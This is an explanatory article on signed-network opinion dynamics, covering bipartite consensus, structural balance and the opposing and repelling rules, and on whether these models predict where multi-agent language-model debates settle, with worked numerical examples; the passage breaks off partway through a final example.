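# Does bipartite consensus on signed networks predict where adversarial AI debate settles?

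## Averaging, opposition and AI debate: the question explained

Opinion dynamics studies mathematically how the members of a group change one another's views. Its oldest models assume that people drift towards the views of those they trust. Signed-network models add distrust by giving every link between two members a plus or minus sign. A member moves towards the views of its positive neighbours and against those of its negative ones. One of the main theorems about these networks gives the conditions under which a group ends in two stable, opposed camps, an outcome called bipartite consensus.

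Since 2023 AI researchers have built similar groups out of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In peer debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers or criticisms, and revise over a few rounds. In some versions, researchers instruct certain models to disagree with others, so a signed network seems a natural way to describe the debate. If that description holds, researchers could predict where a debate will end before running it, based on which models support or criticise each other.

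### A debate in two rounds

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, give an example in which three copies of ChatGPT debate a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of exam knowledge. A cube has a positive integer on each face. Each corner has the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and the corner numbers add up to 1001. What do the face numbers add up to? The options are 18, 13, 1001 and 31.

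In the first round the models answer separately. Agent 1 chooses 18, Agent 2 chooses 1001 and Agent 3 chooses 31. Each then receives the other two replies, with their reasoning, and a request for an updated answer. In the second round all three choose 31, which is right. (The corner numbers add up to the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, the faces add up to 7 + 11 + 13.)

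These experiments usually used three agents and two rounds, and the method needs only prompts, with no extra training. When the prompts encouraged the models to hold on to their own solutions, debates lasted longer and ended in better answers. Du and colleagues found the models rather agreeable on the whole and suspected that training on human feedback was the reason. They also noted that such debates are not guaranteed to converge, although theirs almost always did.

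*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) appeared in the same month and made the method more adversarial. It addressed a weakness of self-reflection, in which a model that is confident in an answer tends to produce no new ideas when it checks its own work. In its version of debate, one model puts forward a view, a second is told "You disagree with the affirmative side's points", and a third judges the debate, ends it and extracts the answer. One test question asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. A model that reflected on its own confirmed the intuitive but wrong answer, 3. In the debate, the opposing model argued for 4, because the trip around the large circle adds a turn, and the judge agreed. On 200 such counter-intuitive questions, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 from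 26% to 37%.

The judge makes this design similar to judged debate, in which two models argue assigned opposite sides and a separate judge decides. The debaters in judged debate need not revise their positions, so lasting disagreement between them is built into the format and is not evidence of how views spread.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) represent peer debate as a graph in *Debate or Vote*. Each agent is a node, and a link joins two agents that see each other's answers. All agents update simultaneously using the previous round's answers, and a majority vote after the last round decides the result. This is nearly the form that opinion dynamics requires, but the graph shows only who reads whom. A signed-network model must also specify how strongly each agent responds to another's answer and whether it moves toward or away from it.

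### The averaging rule

The standard rule for that response goes back to the social psychologist John French, who wanted to measure social power in the 1950s, and to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who in 1974 was looking for a way to merge the probability estimates of several experts. Let an agent's state be a number that stands for its view of a claim, from -1 (surely false) to +1 (surely true). Under the DeGroot rule, each agent's next state is a fixed weighted average of its own state and its neighbours' states:

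x(t+1) = W x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of all states after t rounds and W is a table of weights. Row i holds the weights agent i gives to every agent, including itself. No weight is negative, and every row sums to 1.

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, use a group of three agents in a line. Agents 1 and 3 see only Agent 2, while Agent 2 sees both of them, and each takes the plain average of everything it sees, including its own state. The rows of W are therefore (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). Suppose that Agents 1 and 2 start out sure that a claim is true and Agent 3 sure that it is false:

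| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | -1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Limit | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The gap between Agents 1 and 3 halves in every round. The limit is a weighted average of the starting states, with weights 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Agent 2 has the largest weight because both other agents listen to it. If Agent 2 is the doubter instead, the limit drops from 0.43 to 0.14. After two rounds, the length of a typical AI debate, the three agents' states still differ noticeably.

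Averaging does not always end in agreement. A set of agents is closed if its members all influence one another, directly or through a chain, and nobody outside the set influences them. It is periodic if the lengths of all its loops of influence share a divisor greater than 1. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that a group reaches agreement from every starting point if and only if it contains exactly one closed set and that set is not periodic. For example, if two agents each adopt the other's view completely and start at +1 and -1, they swap values at every step and never agree. If every agent gives some weight to its own previous state, no closed set is periodic, and agreement requires only that at least one agent's influence reaches all the others.

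A group with two closed sets can stay divided permanently. For example, if two agents disagree and never change their minds, a third agent who gives their opinions equal weight ends up halfway between them. A lasting split therefore doesn't require hostility, so a split in an AI debate is weak evidence on its own that negative links caused it.

### What a negative link adds

An agent that averages can move towards a neighbour or disregard it, but it cannot move away, and the group can never leave its convex hull, the range between its lowest and highest states. A negative link represents a response that averaging leaves out, in which a neighbour's confidence in a claim counts against that claim. *Dynamics over Signed Networks* (Shi, Altafini and Baras, 2017) describes two versions. Under the opposing rule an agent moves towards the opposite of its neighbour's state, and under the repelling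 rule it moves away from that state. The two rules can move an agent in different directions. If an agent at +0.9 is negatively linked to a neighbour at +0.6, the opposing rule pulls the agent down towards -0.6, whereas the repelling rule pushes it further up.

A critic in an AI debate looks like an agent at the end of a negative link. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* instructs the second debater to dispute whatever the first has put forward. If the first had argued for 4 turns of the circle, the second would have had to argue against 4. Its position depends on its neighbour's with the sign reversed, much as the opposing rule requires.

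The likeness is only partial. A negative link describes how an agent's view responds, but a model can write a criticism on instruction without changing the answer it would give if asked. The model that receives the criticism may find it convincing and move towards the critic, as it would along a positive link. In the cube debate, Agents 1 and 2 read an answer that contradicted their own and adopted it. Hostility is also mutual in the networks that Shi and colleagues study, whereas a debate prompt can instruct only one of two models to oppose the other.

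### How a debate can end

The cube question ended in agreement on the right answer, but agreement on a wrong answer looks the same from inside the debate. In another exchange from Du and colleagues, two models had to work out how many people attended a concert, given that a report of 48 overstated the number by 20%. One model began with the correct answer, 40, and the other with 38.4, but by the third round both gave 38. Averaging the first two answers could not have produced 38, because it lies outside the range between them. The models had instead reasoned that an audience must be a whole number and rounded down. W contains no information about which answer is true, so the DeGroot rule treats agreement on a right answer and agreement on a wrong one alike.

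A debate may also end in polarisation, a lasting split into groups with clearly different answers, whatever the cause. Bipartite consensus is a narrower outcome in which one camp settles on a value and the other on its exact opposite. A group with some members at +0.9 and the rest at +0.2 has polarised but has not reached bipartite consensus. A majority vote at the end of a debate can hide a split, because five agents divided three to two produce a single answer, just as five unanimous agents do. To detect the split, an experimenter has to look at the individual answers before the vote.

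In general indecision, or neutralisation, every agent's state goes to zero, so no agent favours either side. A multiple-choice format hides this outcome too, since a model that favours no option still has to pick one.

Finally, a debate may never settle, as with the two agents who trade places. Delay can also cause this. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) models a group in which some agents check the evidence and push the rest towards the truth, but work from out-of-date beliefs. Suppose that all agents share an error of 1 and that the correction is just strong enough to cancel the error it responds to. An immediate correction removes the error in one round, but a correction based on the previous round's error makes the error cycle through 1, 1, 0, -1, -1, 0 forever. A stronger delayed correction makes the swings grow. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of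 the field, uses "polarization" for groups that fail to converge because they are periodic, even though such groups have no stable camps, while Proskurnikov and Tempo write that opinions oscillate.

### The hypothesis and what it assumes

The hypothesis is that the outcome of a peer debate about a claim can be predicted from who supports and who criticises whom, together with the agents' states in the first round. If the agents fall into two camps with only support inside each and only criticism between them, a pattern called structural balance, the debate should end in bipartite consensus between those camps, and the starting states should determine the value on which each camp settles. If no such division exists, every state should go to zero.

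This prediction is demanding because it specifies each camp's members and final view, as well as a split. A debate that divides along other lines counts against it as much as one that ends in agreement. Even a correct forecast has to be compared with the models' starting answers, because if the models in each camp started with the same answer and kept it, the camps would match the prediction although no model had influenced another. The prediction also rests on four assumptions, none of which can safely be made for language models.

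The signs must be real and stable. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) changed a neighbour's stated opinion and measured how far a model's own stated opinion moved in response. This response, called the coupling gain, is 0 for a model that ignores its neighbour and 1 for a model that copies it. Across five leading models, it ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Faced with a hostile neighbour, even models that began with a strong opinion moved towards the neighbour's opinion or stayed put. This is evidence against negative links arising spontaneously, but it does not show what happens when a prompt demands opposition. The signs may also be unstable. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (2026) assigns signs to pairs of responses, which may support or contradict each other, rather than to permanent agents. Such signs can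 change whenever a model revises its answer, which makes them partly a product of the debate rather than a fixed cause of its outcome.

Bipartite consensus requires an answer to have an opposite. A single claim meets this condition, since -1 is the opposite of +1, but the cube question has four options and none is the opposite of 31. One way round this is to track each agent's agreement with the claim "the answer is 31", which puts Agents 1 and 2 near -1 and Agent 3 near +1. Agents 1 and 2 then appear to be in the same camp, although one had chosen 18 and the other 1001. Weak balance, a looser notion of balance, allows several mutually hostile groups. But according to *Adaptive Collective Decision-Making in Signed Networks* (2026), the opposing and repelling rules do not by themselves give a unified account of agreement, polarisation and clustering.

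In the classical model, as *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) explains, a weight depends only on the wiring, not on the value or framing of the message. Equal weights in the cube debate would have moved all three agents to -1/3 on the claim that the answer is 31. Instead, Agent 3 started in a minority of one and converted the other two. A very large weight on Agent 3 would reproduce this, but choosing that weight in advance would require knowing which agent had the good argument.

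*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports a more systematic test. The researchers kept the network and the agents' identities fixed and reversed only the stance of the opening posts, on topics such as gun policy and healthcare. The average shift in belief changed direction in three of four combinations of model and set-up; with GPT-4.1, for example, it went from +0.093 to -0.141. In the fourth, a strong leaning in GPT-4o kept the shift positive. The network's structure alone therefore does not determine the direction of change. The reversals do not rule out fixed weights, however, because a linear model also reverses its output when its inputs change sign.

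Lastly, nothing outside the network may influence the agents. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, directly tested the DeGroot rule on groups of 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which discussed subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The groups usually came close to agreement, and their disagreement shrank at about the speed the rule predicts for the network. But the rule correctly forecast whether final opinions would be for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could still turn against it, while on veganism the models leaned in favour.

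*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) allows for this by adding two pulls to the average, one towards each agent's first opinion and one towards a fixed leaning that comes from training. The three weights add up to 1. If first opinions exert no lasting pull, even a small weight on the leaning is enough for repeated averaging to bring every agent to it, wherever the agents started and whichever of them listen to one another.

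## The opposing rule and the two-camp theorem

The theorem behind the two-camp prediction combines work from psychology and control theory. In the 1940s and 1950s, psychologists worked out which patterns of liking and hostility are mutually consistent. Control theorists showed in the 2010s how opinions change in networks with such patterns.

### Structural balance

Heider (1946), in *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization*, considered groups of three, such as two people and a thing that each likes or dislikes. A triad is balanced if all three relations are positive, or if one is positive and two are negative. For example, two friends and a film they both dislike form a balanced triad, but the triad is unbalanced if only one of them dislikes the film. Heider expected people to feel tension in an unbalanced triad and to change one of its relations. He did not consider three negative relations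 a good balance either, because that case is "too indetermined".

Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, extended the idea to groups of any size by representing a group as a signed network, or signed graph. A cycle is a route along the links that returns to its starting point without passing through any other point twice. A graph is balanced if no cycle has an odd number of negative links.

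Their structure theorem shows that a graph passes this test exactly when its agents divide into two mutually hostile camps. If the camps exist, only the links between them are negative, and any cycle must cross between them an even number of times to return to its start, so it has an even number of negative links. Conversely, if the graph is balanced, we can find the camps by tracing routes from any one agent to all the others. Agents reached through an even number of negative links join its camp, and the rest form the other. All routes between two agents in a balanced graph have the same sign, so no agent is assigned to both camps.

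One camp may be empty, so a group with only positive links is balanced. A group without cycles is also balanced, whatever the signs of its links. An example is a debate in which several models exchange messages only with one central model.

Cartwright and Harary also distinguished a missing link from a negative one. They reanalysed an experiment by the psychologist Jordan, who had asked people to rate how unpleasant they found 64 imagined situations with three parties. Jordan had counted "no sort of bond" between two parties as a negative relation. When Cartwright and Harary counted it as no link at all, the average unpleasantness was 39 for balanced situations, 66 for unbalanced ones and 51 for those that no longer contained a cycle. By the same reasoning, two AI models that never read each other's answers have no link, however much their answers conflict.

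The two-camp prediction already appears in their paper. Suppose people who like each other can change each other's minds in the direction they intend, and people who dislike each other produce the opposite effect. In a balanced group, all influence within a camp is positive, even when it passes through outsiders, and all influence between camps is negative, so opinions should become uniform within each camp and opposed between them. Evidence from the time gave this some support. In discussion groups that Horowitz, Lyons and Perlmutter studied, people tended to disagree with the views they attributed to members they disliked. But they also tended to assume that other members, liked or disliked, shared their own view.

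Balance is rare if signs are assigned at random. A count in Altafini's *Consensus problems on networks with antagonistic interactions* (2013) implies that when four agents are all linked to one another, only 8 of the 64 possible sign patterns are balanced. With ten agents, the share drops to about one in 69 billion. Many real social networks are nevertheless close to balance (Schaub, Delvenne and colleagues, *Structured networks and coarse-grained descriptions*, 2018), which suggests that people adjust their relationships over time. A researcher who writes the prompts for an AI debate can create balance from the start by assigning the models to two teams.

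### The opposing rule

Under the opposing rule, an agent i with a negative link to a neighbour j updates its state as follows:

x_i(t+1) = (1 − β) x_i(t) − β x_j(t)

The strength of the link is a number β between 0 and 1. In each round the agent moves a fraction β of the way from its own state to the opposite of its neighbour's.

Suppose two agents start at +0.9 and +0.6, so both believe the claim, and β is 0.25. After one round they are at +0.525 and +0.225. The sum of their states halves every round while the difference stays at 0.3, so they converge to +0.15 and -0.15. The less confident agent ends up disbelieving the claim, although neither agent argued that it was false.

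In a network, each agent adds up the effects of all its links. Positive links have strength α and negative links have strength β:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + α Σ₊ [x_j(t) − x_i(t)] − β Σ₋ [x_j(t) + x_i(t)]

The first sum runs over the agent's positive neighbours and the second over its negative neighbours. Shi and colleagues require α + β to be smaller than 1/d, where d is the largest number of neighbours any agent has. This ensures that each agent gives its previous state a positive weight, so the absolute values of the weights in its update add up to 1.

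Without such a condition, the group may never settle. If two opponents start at 0.8 and 0.4 and each jumps all the way to the opposite of the other's state (β = 1), they go to -0.4 and -0.8, then back to 0.8 and 0.4, and so on forever.

Under this condition, the largest absolute value among the agents' states can never grow, a guarantee the repelling rule lacks. Opposition can move agents outside the convex hull of their starting states, as it did with the pair above, but no agent can become more extreme than the most extreme agent was at the start.

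### The theorem

Altafini proved the theorem for opinions that change continuously, and Shi and colleagues give a version for opinions that change in separate rounds. Their version applies to a connected network with mutual links, at least one of them negative, whose agents follow the rule above and meet the step-size condition.

If the network is balanced, with camps V₁ and V₂, every agent in V₁ ends at m and every agent in V₂ ends at -m, where

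m = (sum of starting states in V₁ − sum of starting states in V₂) / n

and n is the number of agents. If the network is unbalanced, every agent ends at zero, wherever it started.

The value m is a signed mean, the average of the starting states after the signs in one camp are reversed. It does not depend on α or β, which affect only how quickly the group settles. Nor does it depend on the number or placement of links, as long as the network stays connected and the camps stay the same. A balanced group can still end at zero if m is zero, so balance guarantees two opposed camps only for almost all starting states.

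### Why a balanced network splits

The proof turns the signed network into an ordinary averaging network. It gives each agent a new state z, which equals x for agents in V₁ and −x for agents in V₂.

A positive link inside V₁ pulls x_i towards x_j, so it pulls z_i towards z_j. The same holds inside V₂, where z = −x for both agents. A negative link between agent i in V₁ and agent j in V₂ changes x_i by −β(x_j + x_i). Since x_i = z_i and x_j = −z_j, this equals β(z_j − z_i), which is the ordinary pull of a positive link. The same calculation works for agent j. Every link therefore acts as a positive link on the z states, so they follow the DeGroot rule.

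The group is connected and every agent keeps part of its own state, so the z states converge to a common value. Each link is equally strong in both directions, so whatever one agent gains from it the other loses, and the sum of the z states never changes. The common value is therefore m, the average of the starting z states. Undoing the sign change for V₂ puts the agents in V₁ at m and those in V₂ at -m.

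The proof shows that a two-camp split is mathematically equivalent to agreement, because reversing the sign of one camp's values makes them equal to the other camp's.

### Why imbalance leads to zero

Altafini considers where an unbalanced group could come to rest. The total tension in a network is a sum of squares, with a term (x_i − x_j)² for each positive link and (x_i + x_j)² for each negative one, each weighted by the link's strength. The group is at rest only when this sum is zero, and because no square is negative, every term must be zero. Positively linked agents must therefore have equal states, and negatively linked agents exactly opposite ones.

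Around a cycle with an odd number of negative links, these requirements change the state's sign an odd number of times, so the first agent's state must equal its own opposite. Only zero does, so all agents on the cycle must be at zero. The remaining links then force every agent connected to the cycle to zero as well.

*Exponential Convergence of the Discrete-Time Altafini Model* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2015) uses a different argument, introduced by Hendrickx. It gives every agent a double that always holds the opposite state. Opposing a neighbour is then the same as trusting that neighbour's double, so the enlarged group has only positive links and follows the DeGroot rule. If the original network is balanced, the enlarged one splits into two separate groups, each made up of one camp and the doubles of the other. If it is unbalanced, everyone in the enlarged group is connected, so all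 of them must agree. Each agent's state then equals its opposite, so it must be zero.

### Two teams of two

Suppose that four agents all read one another. Agents 1 and 2 form one camp and Agents 3 and 4 the other. They start at 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and -0.6, so three of them lean towards the claim. The signed mean is (0.8 + 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.6)/4 = 0.4. With α and β both at 0.15, which meets the step-size condition, the states change as follows:

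| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | -0.60 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.40 | -0.16 | -0.48 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.40 | -0.30 | -0.43 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | -0.36 | -0.41 |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0.40 | -0.40 | -0.40 |

Agent 3 changes sides in the first round. Its ally doubts the claim and its two opponents believe it, and under the opposing rule all three opinions move Agent 3 toward doubt. A forecast based only on starting opinions would put three agents on one side and one on the other. The theorem predicts two on each side, so an experiment with this design could distinguish between the two forecasts.

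Suppose all four agents start at +0.5. The two camps cancel out, so the signed mean is zero and every agent ends undecided. Each agent is at 0.2 after the first round and 0.08 after the second. If the camps are three against one instead, the signed mean is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.25. The three allies end at +0.25, half as confident as before, and the fourth agent ends at −0.25.

If the claim is true, the rule has destroyed a correct unanimous answer in both cases. In general, if a group begins unanimous at s, one camp ends at s times the difference in camp sizes, divided by n, and the other camp ends at the opposite value. With nine allies and one opponent, the majority keeps 80% of its confidence, but the opponent ends by rejecting the claim with equal strength. A wrong unanimous answer would break up in the same way, because neither the opposing rule nor the DeGroot rule depends on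 whether the claim is true.

This matters when a researcher assigns the teams before the models answer. Taken literally, the theorem implies that telling two pairs of models to oppose each other on an easy question will make all four abandon the answer. If the signs instead follow the answers, so that models support those who agree with them and oppose those who do not, there is much less for the theorem to predict. A group that starts at 0.5, 0.5, -0.5 and -0.5, with the positive pair in one camp and the negative pair in the other, is already at its limit, so it never moves.

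### Three mutual critics

More criticism need not produce a deeper split. When three models all criticise one another, their network is a triangle with three negative links, an odd number, so it is unbalanced and every state goes to zero. If Agent 1 believes the claim, Agents 2 and 3 should both reject it, but then they agree with each other, and the negative link between them pushes their states apart. De Pasquale and Valcher note in *Consensus for Clusters of Agents with Cooperative and Antagonistic Relationships* that every state also goes to zero whenever a connected group can be divided into three or more hostile camps but not into two.

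The critics can look split on their way to zero. Suppose the three critics start at 1, 1 and -1 with β at 0.25. After one round they are at 0.5, 0.5 and -1, and after three rounds at about 0.28, 0.28 and -0.56. An experimenter who stopped there would see a two-to-one split, although the model predicts it will fade. If all three start at +1, they reach zero in a single round.

The outcome also depends on which agents read each other. Four critics who all read one another neutralise, because any three of them form an unbalanced triangle. If the four sit in a ring and each criticises only its two neighbours, the only cycle has four negative links, an even number, so the network is balanced. Agents 1 and 3 then end up on one side and Agents 2 and 4 on the other. Members of the same camp never exchange messages and are on the same side only because they have the same opponents.

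### One-way influence

In many debates influence is not equal in both directions. Altafini extended the theorem to directed links, on the condition that every agent influences every other, at least through a chain, and that no pair of agents has a positive link one way and a negative link the other. Balance still decides between a split and zero, but the plain average becomes a weighted one:

m = Σ w_j x_j(0) over V₁ − Σ w_j x_j(0) over V₂

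The weights w add up to 1 and measure each agent's long-run influence. They are the weights the group would have under the DeGroot rule if all its links were positive.

The earlier example had three agents in a line, with weights 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. If the link between Agents 2 and 3 is made negative in both directions, the earlier starting states of 1, 1 and -1 don't change, because Agent 3 already holds the exact opposite of Agent 2's view. If all three agents start at +1, Agents 1 and 2 end at 0.43 and Agent 3 ends at -0.43.

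The theory predicts no lasting split when only one of two agents is hostile to the other. Suppose a proposer takes a critic's view seriously, while the critic has instructions to oppose whatever the proposer believes. This is arguably the closest match to a debate with one assigned opponent. The link is positive one way and negative the other, so the pair forms a cycle with one negative link. Liu and colleagues, whose version of the theorem allows such pairs, count it as unbalanced, and both agents must end at zero. If each gives half the weight to its own state and both start at +1, the proposer's states over the next four rounds are 1, 0.5, 0 and -0.25, and the critic's are 0, -0.5, -0.5 and -0.25. The two are on opposite sides after the second round and on the same side after the fourth.

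If the proposer ignores the critic, it keeps its starting view and the critic moves to the exact opposite. This is the simplest case of a network in which some agents only listen. Du, Meng and Du (2021), in *Characterization of Collective Behaviors for Directed Signed Networks*, describe the general pattern for a group with a single set of leading agents, who influence one another and everyone else but are not influenced by the rest. If the leaders are balanced, they split between m and -m, and each listener settles at one of those values or between them. A fifth agent that reads the two teams of two above, and trusts all four members equally, would settle at zero. If it read only two members of the first camp and one of the second, it would settle at about 0.13. If the leaders are unbalanced, the whole group goes to zero.

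### Changing signs and speed

A split also requires the camps to stay the same. Liu and colleagues give an example with three agents in which every round is balanced on its own. In odd rounds Agents 1 and 3 are allied against Agent 2, and in even rounds Agents 1 and 2 are allied against Agent 3. The agents start perfectly split, at 1, -1 and 1. The first round changes nothing, but after four rounds their states are 0, 0.25 and 0.25, and all three end at zero. More generally, Liu and colleagues show that when influence keeps reaching everyone in a group, two camps can last only if links that contradict the division eventually stop appearing. In an AI debate, alliances could shift in this way if signs attach to answers rather than speakers.

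On a fixed network, the distance to the limit shrinks exponentially. In the example with two teams of two, the remaining distance shrinks by 60% each round. Shi and colleagues infer that, with mutual links and small α and β, adding a link to a balanced network speeds up convergence as long as the network stays balanced. Liu and colleagues prove a minimum convergence speed for a very wide range of networks, but it is far too low to be useful for a short debate. For the same four agents, it guarantees a reduction of only about 0.14% per round.

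In a large group, imbalance can also take a long time to show. Altafini simulated a balanced network of 1,000 agents, which separated into two camps, and then changed the signs of a few links. One changed sign is enough to make zero the only possible limit, but in the simulation the states approached zero very slowly.

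## The repelling rule and its tipping point

Under the opposing rule, an unbalanced group always ends with nobody holding a view. Shi, Proutiere and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Beliefs over Signed Social Networks*, found this hard to justify from observations of real groups. They studied a rule in which enemies move away from each other's views instead of towards the opposite of those views.

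### Moving away from a neighbour

Under the repelling rule, an agent i with a negative link to a neighbour j updates its state as follows:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + β [x_i(t) − x_j(t)]

Under the repelling rule, an agent moves away from its neighbour by β times the gap between them. Suppose again that two opponents start at 0.9 and 0.6 and that β is 0.25. They move to 0.975 and 0.525 after one round and to about 1.09 and 0.41 after two. The gap grows by half each round, while the average stays at 0.75. The opposing rule instead kept this pair's gap at 0.3 and shrank the average to zero.

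The repelling rule depends only on differences between states, so adding the same amount to every state shifts the results by that amount and changes nothing else. Zero therefore has no special meaning, and the rule also works for quantities that have no opposite, such as an estimate of concert attendance.

In a network, each agent adds up the pulls of its positive neighbours and the pushes of its negative ones:

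x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + α Σ₊ [x_j(t) − x_i(t)] − β Σ₋ [x_j(t) − x_i(t)]

### The tipping point

Positive links narrow gaps and negative links widen them. A theorem by Shi, Altafini and Baras shows when each effect wins. It applies to networks with mutual links in which the positive links alone connect everyone, and it requires α to be smaller than 1/d, where d is the largest number of positive neighbours any agent has. For every such network there is a critical strength β*:

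- If β is below β*, all agents reach the plain average of their starting states.
- If β is above β*, the states grow without limit from almost all starting points.

The main exception is a group that starts in exact agreement, which never moves. Small values of α and β affect only the speed under the opposing rule, but under the repelling rule their ratio can decide the outcome, so knowing who supports and who criticises whom is not enough for a forecast.

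If the positive links do not connect the whole group, any amount of repulsion makes views diverge. Positive links cannot change the average view of the members they connect, so they cannot pull two separate parts of the group back together once repulsion starts to drive them apart.

Every group with two hostile camps is in this position, because no positive link joins the camps. The networks that produce bipartite consensus under the opposing rule therefore always diverge under the repelling rule. The two teams of two from the earlier example started at 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and -0.6, with α and β both at 0.15. The repelling rule moves them to 1.04, 0.64, -0.04 and -0.84 after one round and to 1.42, 1.02, -0.42 and -1.22 after two. Agent 3 changes sides, as before, but the gap between the team averages grows by 60% per round.

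### A triangle with one hostile link

The smallest network with a tipping point above zero has three agents. Agent 2 has positive links to Agents 1 and 3, who have a negative link to each other. To find β*, we can look for patterns of states that the update multiplies by a single number without changing their shape. Mathematicians call such patterns eigenvectors and the multipliers eigenvalues. The triangle has three:

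| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Multiplier per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | -1 | 1 − α + 2β |
| 1 | -2 | 1 | 1 − 3α |

In the middle row, Agents 1 and 3 are in conflict and Agent 2 is halfway between them. Agent 2, at distance 1, pulls Agent 1 down by α, and Agent 3, at distance 2, pushes it up by 2β, so Agent 1 moves from 1 to 1 − α + 2β. Agent 3 moves the same distance in the opposite direction. Agent 2 stays at 0 because the pulls on it are equal and opposite.

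Any set of starting states is a mixture of these patterns. The first, agreement, persists. The third always dies out because α must be smaller than 1/2 here. The conflict pattern dies out only if 1 − α + 2β is less than 1, which means β must be below a critical strength of α/2, half the positive strength.

If α is 0.3, the tipping point is at 0.15. Suppose the agents start at 0.6, 0.2 and -0.2. Agent 2 stays at the average of 0.2 throughout, and the two opponents move as follows:

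| β | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.56 and -0.16 | 0.49 and -0.09 | 0.34 and 0.06 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 and -0.20 | 0.60 and -0.20 | 0.60 and -0.20 | 0.60 and -0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 and -0.24 | 0.73 and -0.33 | 1.24 and -0.84 | None |

After three rounds the groups still look similar, although one is moving toward agreement and another toward unlimited conflict. Exactly at the tipping point, attraction and repulsion cancel and the three agents keep three different views. *Adaptive Collective Decision-Making in Signed Networks* gives a larger example, in which raising the strength of one hostile link from 1 to 4 replaces agreement with lasting clusters.

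Even below the tipping point, a group can become more extreme before it agrees. If the agents start at 1, 1 and -1 and β is 0.1, Agent 1 first moves to 1.2. Shi, Altafini and Baras prove that if β is below β* and α is small enough, each agent's state eventually becomes a weighted average of the starting states, with only positive weights. In this triangle that takes four rounds, which is more than many AI debates have.

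Under the opposing rule, the agents in the same triangle all move to zero, or indecision, because the triangle is unbalanced. Starting from 0.6, 0.2 and -0.2, with β at 0.1, they reach about 0.26, 0.15 and -0.01 after three rounds and then continue toward zero. With the same signs, strengths and starting states, the repelling rule predicts agreement at 0.2.

### Shared allies raise the tipping point

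An analogy with electrical circuits explains why the critical strength in the triangle is α/2. *On the Robustness of Uncertain Consensus Networks* (2014) treats each link as a resistor whose resistance is the inverse of the link's strength. Together, the positive links act as one resistor between the two opponents. For a network with a single negative link, *On the Definiteness of the Weighted Laplacian* (2014) relates the tipping point to the inverse of that combined resistance.

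In the triangle, the path from Agent 1 through Agent 2 to Agent 3 has two resistors of 1/α in series. Their combined resistance is 2/α, so the tipping point is α/2. A second shared ally would add a parallel path and raise the tipping point to α. A longer chain of allies lowers it, to α/4 for a chain of four positive links between the opponents.

For groups in which everyone reads everyone else, Shi, Proutiere and colleagues derive an exact formula for the tipping point. By this formula, a single hostile pair in a group of ten makes the group diverge only if the two repel each other more than four times as strongly as allies attract. If one critic is hostile to everyone else, the tipping point is zero, because no positive link ties the critic to the group. If each link in a very large group is negative with probability p, the tipping point is p = α/(α + β), where α is the strength of attraction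 and β the strength of repulsion. When the two are equally strong, the group agrees if fewer than half of its links are negative and diverges if more than half are.

One-way hostility can lead two debaters to agree on a view more extreme than either held at the start. Suppose a proposer moves halfway towards its critic in each round, while the critic moves away by a quarter of the gap. If the proposer starts at 0.2 and the critic at -0.2, the proposer follows the retreating critic until both settle at -0.6. If the critic retreats faster than the proposer follows, the gap grows without limit. Under the opposing rule, a pair with one-way hostility ends at zero.

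### Agreement that repulsion cannot break

Shi, Proutiere and colleagues mostly study a version in which one randomly chosen pair meets at a time. They prove that if the spread of opinions in such a group grows without limit, the gap between any two members, even allies, will at some point exceed any given bound.

They also found networks that reach agreement however strong the repulsion is. One example has four agents in a ring of positive links, with negative links across the diagonals. When two allies meet, both adopt the average of their views (α = 1/2). If Agents 1 and 2 meet, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 3, and finally 4 and 1, all four hold exactly the same view. Random meetings eventually produce this sequence, and after that repulsion has no difference to enlarge. This only works if the views are exactly equal. Repulsion could enlarge even a slight random variation in one agent's answer,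 so the example is a poor guide to language models.

### When states have limits

Nobody can be more than certain of a claim, so states that measure belief cannot grow without limit. Shi, Altafini and Baras add limits by resetting any state above +1 to +1 and any state below -1 to -1. Their results hold for any limits of equal size and opposite sign. They again let one random pair meet at a time.

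The first result concerns a balanced network in which everyone is linked to everyone else. If α is below 1/2 and β is large enough, one camp ends at +1 and the other at -1 from almost all starting states. The random order of the meetings can affect which camp ends on which side.

Three meetings are enough to bring an agent into line with its camp. Suppose α is 0.25, β is 4, Agent 1 is at -1, and both its ally Agent 2 and their opponent Agent 3 are at +1.

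1. Agents 1 and 2 meet and move towards each other, to -0.5 and 0.5.
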